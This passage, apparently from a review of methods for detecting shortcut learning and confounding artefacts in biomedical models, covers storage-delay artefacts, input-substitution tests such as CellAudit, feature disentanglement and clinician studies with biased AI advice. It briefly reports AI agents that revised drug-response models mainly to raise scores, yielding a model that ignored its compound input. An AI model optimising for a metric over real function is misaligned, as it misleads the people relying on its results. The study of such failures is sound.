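In the invented model with 10,000 genes, healthy fresh samples score 0 on average and the cutoff for disease is 3. Suppose δ represents the same delay that the patients' samples had. Adding it to the healthy samples raises their average to 4, and the model classifies about 84% of healthy people as ill. The developer needs no labels and only has to run the model twice per sample. A laboratory could avoid the calculation by dividing fresh blood into two tubes, leaving one on the bench, and running the model on both.

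The altered sample has to be realistic. If the developer changes only the suppressor gene from the earlier example, the prediction changes and the model appears to depend on storage. But real storage changes both storage-sensitive genes together, and when the developer does the same, the prediction stays the same. Changing one gene at a time can also create combinations that never occur in patients, and a network's output for those is weak evidence of how it will behave in a hospital.

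Replacing an input can also reveal that a model ignores something it should use. *Discover, Falsify, Revise* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CellAudit, a procedure for models that predict how cells respond to a chemical compound. AI agents had written the models and revised them mainly to improve their scores. On one benchmark, the chosen model's predictions correlated at 0.3153 with the measured responses in held-out data. When the researchers swapped the compound for another, the predictions did not change at all. A model given only the profile of untreated cells did almost as well, at 0.3142.

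The cause was in the code. The model used an attention mechanism, in which the compound was supposed to determine how much weight each item of information received. But there was only one item, and the weights always add up to 1. If the compound gives that item a score of s, its weight is:

eˢ / eˢ = 1

The compound therefore could not affect the result. Attributions would have exposed this error too, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients both assign zero to an input that never changes the output.

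They would have helped less with the other models that Li and colleagues examined. Of 48 models, 47 gave different predictions when the compound changed, but only 20 were clearly more accurate with the correct compound than with a substitute. CellAudit therefore checks separately whether the code lets an input reach the prediction, whether the trained model responds to it, and whether that response improves accuracy.

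To keep the substitutions realistic, the researchers also ran a version that used only compounds observed at the same dose and in the same context. They could do this for 2,927 of the 3,878 samples in one test set, and the model they had chosen for its score still ignored the compound.

A model that passes may need testing again after retraining. Li and colleagues trained each of ten fixed model designs five times on data from a separate project. All 50 models still met the criterion for using the dose, but none met the criterion for using the compound's identity, although they predicted better than a model given data only from untreated cells.

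### Data and access for each test

| Test | Information required | Access to the model | Possible without a held-out split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Labels and sample metadata | Predictions | Yes, with new patients |
| Partial confounder test | Labels and sample metadata | Predictions | Yes, with new patients |
| Shortcut testing | Labels and sample metadata, including for the training patients | Repeated retraining | No |
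| Changing the input | The effect of the suspected artefact on the features | Runs on altered samples | Yes, with any realistic samples |

A hospital that has bought a model could use every test here except shortcut testing. For matching and the partial confounder test, it needs patients whose data weren't used in training. An overfitted model may reproduce its training labels exactly, in which case its predictions for the training patients can't depend on storage once the label is known, even if the model behaves badly with new patients.

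The new patients can come from the same hospital and share the confounder, even though an ordinary held-out split would miss the error in that case. Matching and the partial confounder test can work with a single hospital, unlike leave-one-site-out testing, provided the hospital's handling of samples varied. They fail if every patient's blood was stored and every volunteer's was fresh, because no patient can be matched to a volunteer with the same storage time and there are no differences in storage time to shuffle within either group. Changing the input still works then, because a laboratory can store a volunteer's blood before testing it.

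### Separating technical from biological signal during training

Once a test has confirmed an error, the developer has to correct the model. One approach is to keep technical and biological signals apart from the start, as Rakowski and colleagues did with metadata-guided feature disentanglement. Their network predicts the results of experiments on DNA, and its output for each experiment is:

p = σ(s₁ · w₁ + s₂ · w₂ + b)

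Here s₁ and s₂ are the biological and technical halves of the network's internal features for a stretch of DNA, and w₁ and w₂ are weights based on the corresponding facts about the experiment. The term b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability.

To stop the halves from duplicating each other, two extra networks are trained to predict each half from the other, and the main network is penalised when they succeed. The researchers checked the separation by training a classifier to distinguish true pairs of halves from shuffled pairs. Its accuracy was almost 90% without a penalty, 75% with a simpler penalty that removes only linear relationships, and 50%, no better than guessing, with their penalty.

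The divided network also makes it possible to predict a genetic variant's effect through the biological half alone. Rakowski and colleagues did this by changing the DNA letter while keeping the technical half as it was. They then checked whether the variants with the largest predicted effects included more variants that are known to affect gene activity. At the strictest cutoff, the odds ratio was 1.43 for the biological half, 1.32 for the technical half and 1.42 for an ordinary network, so the biological half did about as well as the ordinary network. The strongest penalty, however, reduced the AUC for recognising enhancers from 0.68 in an ordinary network to 0.58 in the biological half.

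This method uses metadata about experiments, not patients, so a drug-response model would need a different design. Someone also has to decide which facts are technical. If the hospital with the slow courier also treats the sickest patients, a penalty that removes everything related to the hospital will remove some signs of severe disease.

### What a debugging tool would have to demonstrate

All the tests so far start from a suspected error. A debugging tool should also find errors that nobody suspected. Evaluators should therefore plant artefacts that the tool's designers don't know about, including some that affect no known group of genes.

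The tool's false-alarm rate must also be measured on sound models. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a serious error, and a tool flags 8 of those 10. If it also flags 20% of the 90 sound models, only 8 of its 26 alarms, or about 31%, will be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 64% will be correct. The sound models should include some that use suppressors, since these are the most likely to look faulty.

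*ShortKit-ML*, a framework for medical images, brings together methods for detecting shortcuts that researchers had developed largely separately. Running several tests makes false alarms more common, however. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a sound model, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Counting a result as an alarm only when its p-value is below 0.0025 would lower that chance to about 5%, but it would also make real errors harder to detect.

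A warning from a debugging tool should point to a cause that someone can check. If the warning is that genes more sensitive to storage tend to be more important to the model, a developer can leave fresh blood on a bench and run the model again. A warning that the genes look unusual gives the developer no such test to run. The strange microbes in the retracted cancer classifiers were useful because critics could follow them back to the raw counts.

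Users should also learn how much of the model's behaviour an explanation leaves out. For the invented model, a report listing the top 20 genes should show that two thirds of the average patient's score came from elsewhere. The listed genes should come from the model under review. Bensmail proposes reporting the largest share of a published gene list that appears in any one trained model's list. For the averaged list of radiation-resistance genes, that share was less than half.

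### How explanations affect people's decisions

A tool that meets all these requirements still fails if its users make no better decisions. In Adebayo's dog-breed study, most heat-map users who had not been warned did not reject the faulty model. Research with clinicians is more directly relevant, although it concerns diagnosis rather than debugging.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in *JAMA* in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when shown with heat maps. The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points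 without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them.

The difference of about 2 points between the biased conditions was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may have helped the clinicians a little, but they did not prevent most of the harm.

Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. Drew Prinster and colleagues tested this with 220 physicians, most of them radiologists, in a 2024 *Radiology* study. Some saw AI advice with the relevant area of the X-ray marked, and others saw it with comparable images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with comparable images. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%.

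Training in AI may not be enough to prevent this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors who had completed such training access to advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

Even accurate predictions can mislead a doctor who doesn't know what they are based on. If a network has already used signs of frailty in an X-ray, a doctor who then adjusts its prediction for the patient's age and recent fall counts some of the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this, without involving doctors, by combining the hip network's predictions with facts about the patient as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, which was better than the patient facts alone (0.79) but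 slightly worse than a model that learned from the image and the facts together (0.86).

These studies measured how people diagnose one patient with a model's help. Someone deciding whether a hospital should use the model has more time and may be looking for faults, so results on that task could be better.

### A trial with gene-expression data

Researchers could measure this directly in a trial that starts with leukaemia samples a laboratory processed promptly, so the data contain little real storage damage. They would then add the measured effect of a 48-hour delay to the data from some samples before training models to predict drug response.

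To train the faulty models, the researchers would add the storage effect to samples from 80% of responders and 20% of non-responders. For the sound models, they would add it to half of each group. Both sets of models would then learn from data with the same amount of storage damage, but only the faulty ones could use it to predict the response. Without this control, a tool might get credit for detecting damaged samples even if it couldn't detect a faulty model. The researchers would also add the storage effect to fresh samples and run every model on them, keeping only faulty models whose predictions changed substantially and sound models whose predictions hardly changed.

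Leukaemia specialists and computational biologists would each review ten models, five of them faulty, without knowing how many were faulty or what the artefact was. Everyone would see a description of the data and the model's accuracy on a random held-out split. The researchers would assign the analysts at random to three groups:

- One would also receive each model's 50 most important genes.
- One would receive a regression of gene importance on biological and technical metadata.
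- One would receive no explanation.

The last group may do worse than guessing, since the artefact is likely to make the faulty models look more accurate.

In some of the faulty models, the artefact should affect several hundred randomly chosen genes and have no matching column in the metadata. If the metadata group caught the storage models but missed these, its explanations would be useful only for errors somebody had foreseen. Each gene list should come from a single model, and each model should be trained on a different selection of patients. Equally accurate models can have different top genes, and analysts who saw several lists from almost identical models might learn to recognise the familiar list.

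The main result for each group would be:

score = share of faulty models rejected − share of sound models rejected

An analyst who rejects every model or approves every model scores zero. A group that rejected 70% of the faulty models and 60% of the sound ones would score 0.1. A group that rejected 50% of the faulty models but only 10% of the sound ones would score 0.4 and be far more useful to a hospital.

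The trial would have to be fairly large. If one group rejected 50% of the faulty models and another rejected 70%, the researchers would need about 93 independent judgements of faulty models per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But judgements by the same person tend to agree. If their correlation were 0.2 and each analyst made five judgements, each group would need about 34 analysts, or roughly 100 in all. Allowing for several comparisons between groups would raise that number.

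After giving a verdict, each analyst could choose one follow-up test, such as matching patients by storage time, hospital or sequencing kit. The researchers would record how often the chosen test would have exposed the planted error. An explanation might help many analysts choose the right test even if few of them reached the right verdict.

This design would compare ways of explaining a gene model, but it could not show whether genes are harder to judge than images. To test that, the researchers would have to give radiologists the same task, using a set of X-rays planted with an artefact that has a similar effect on predictions.
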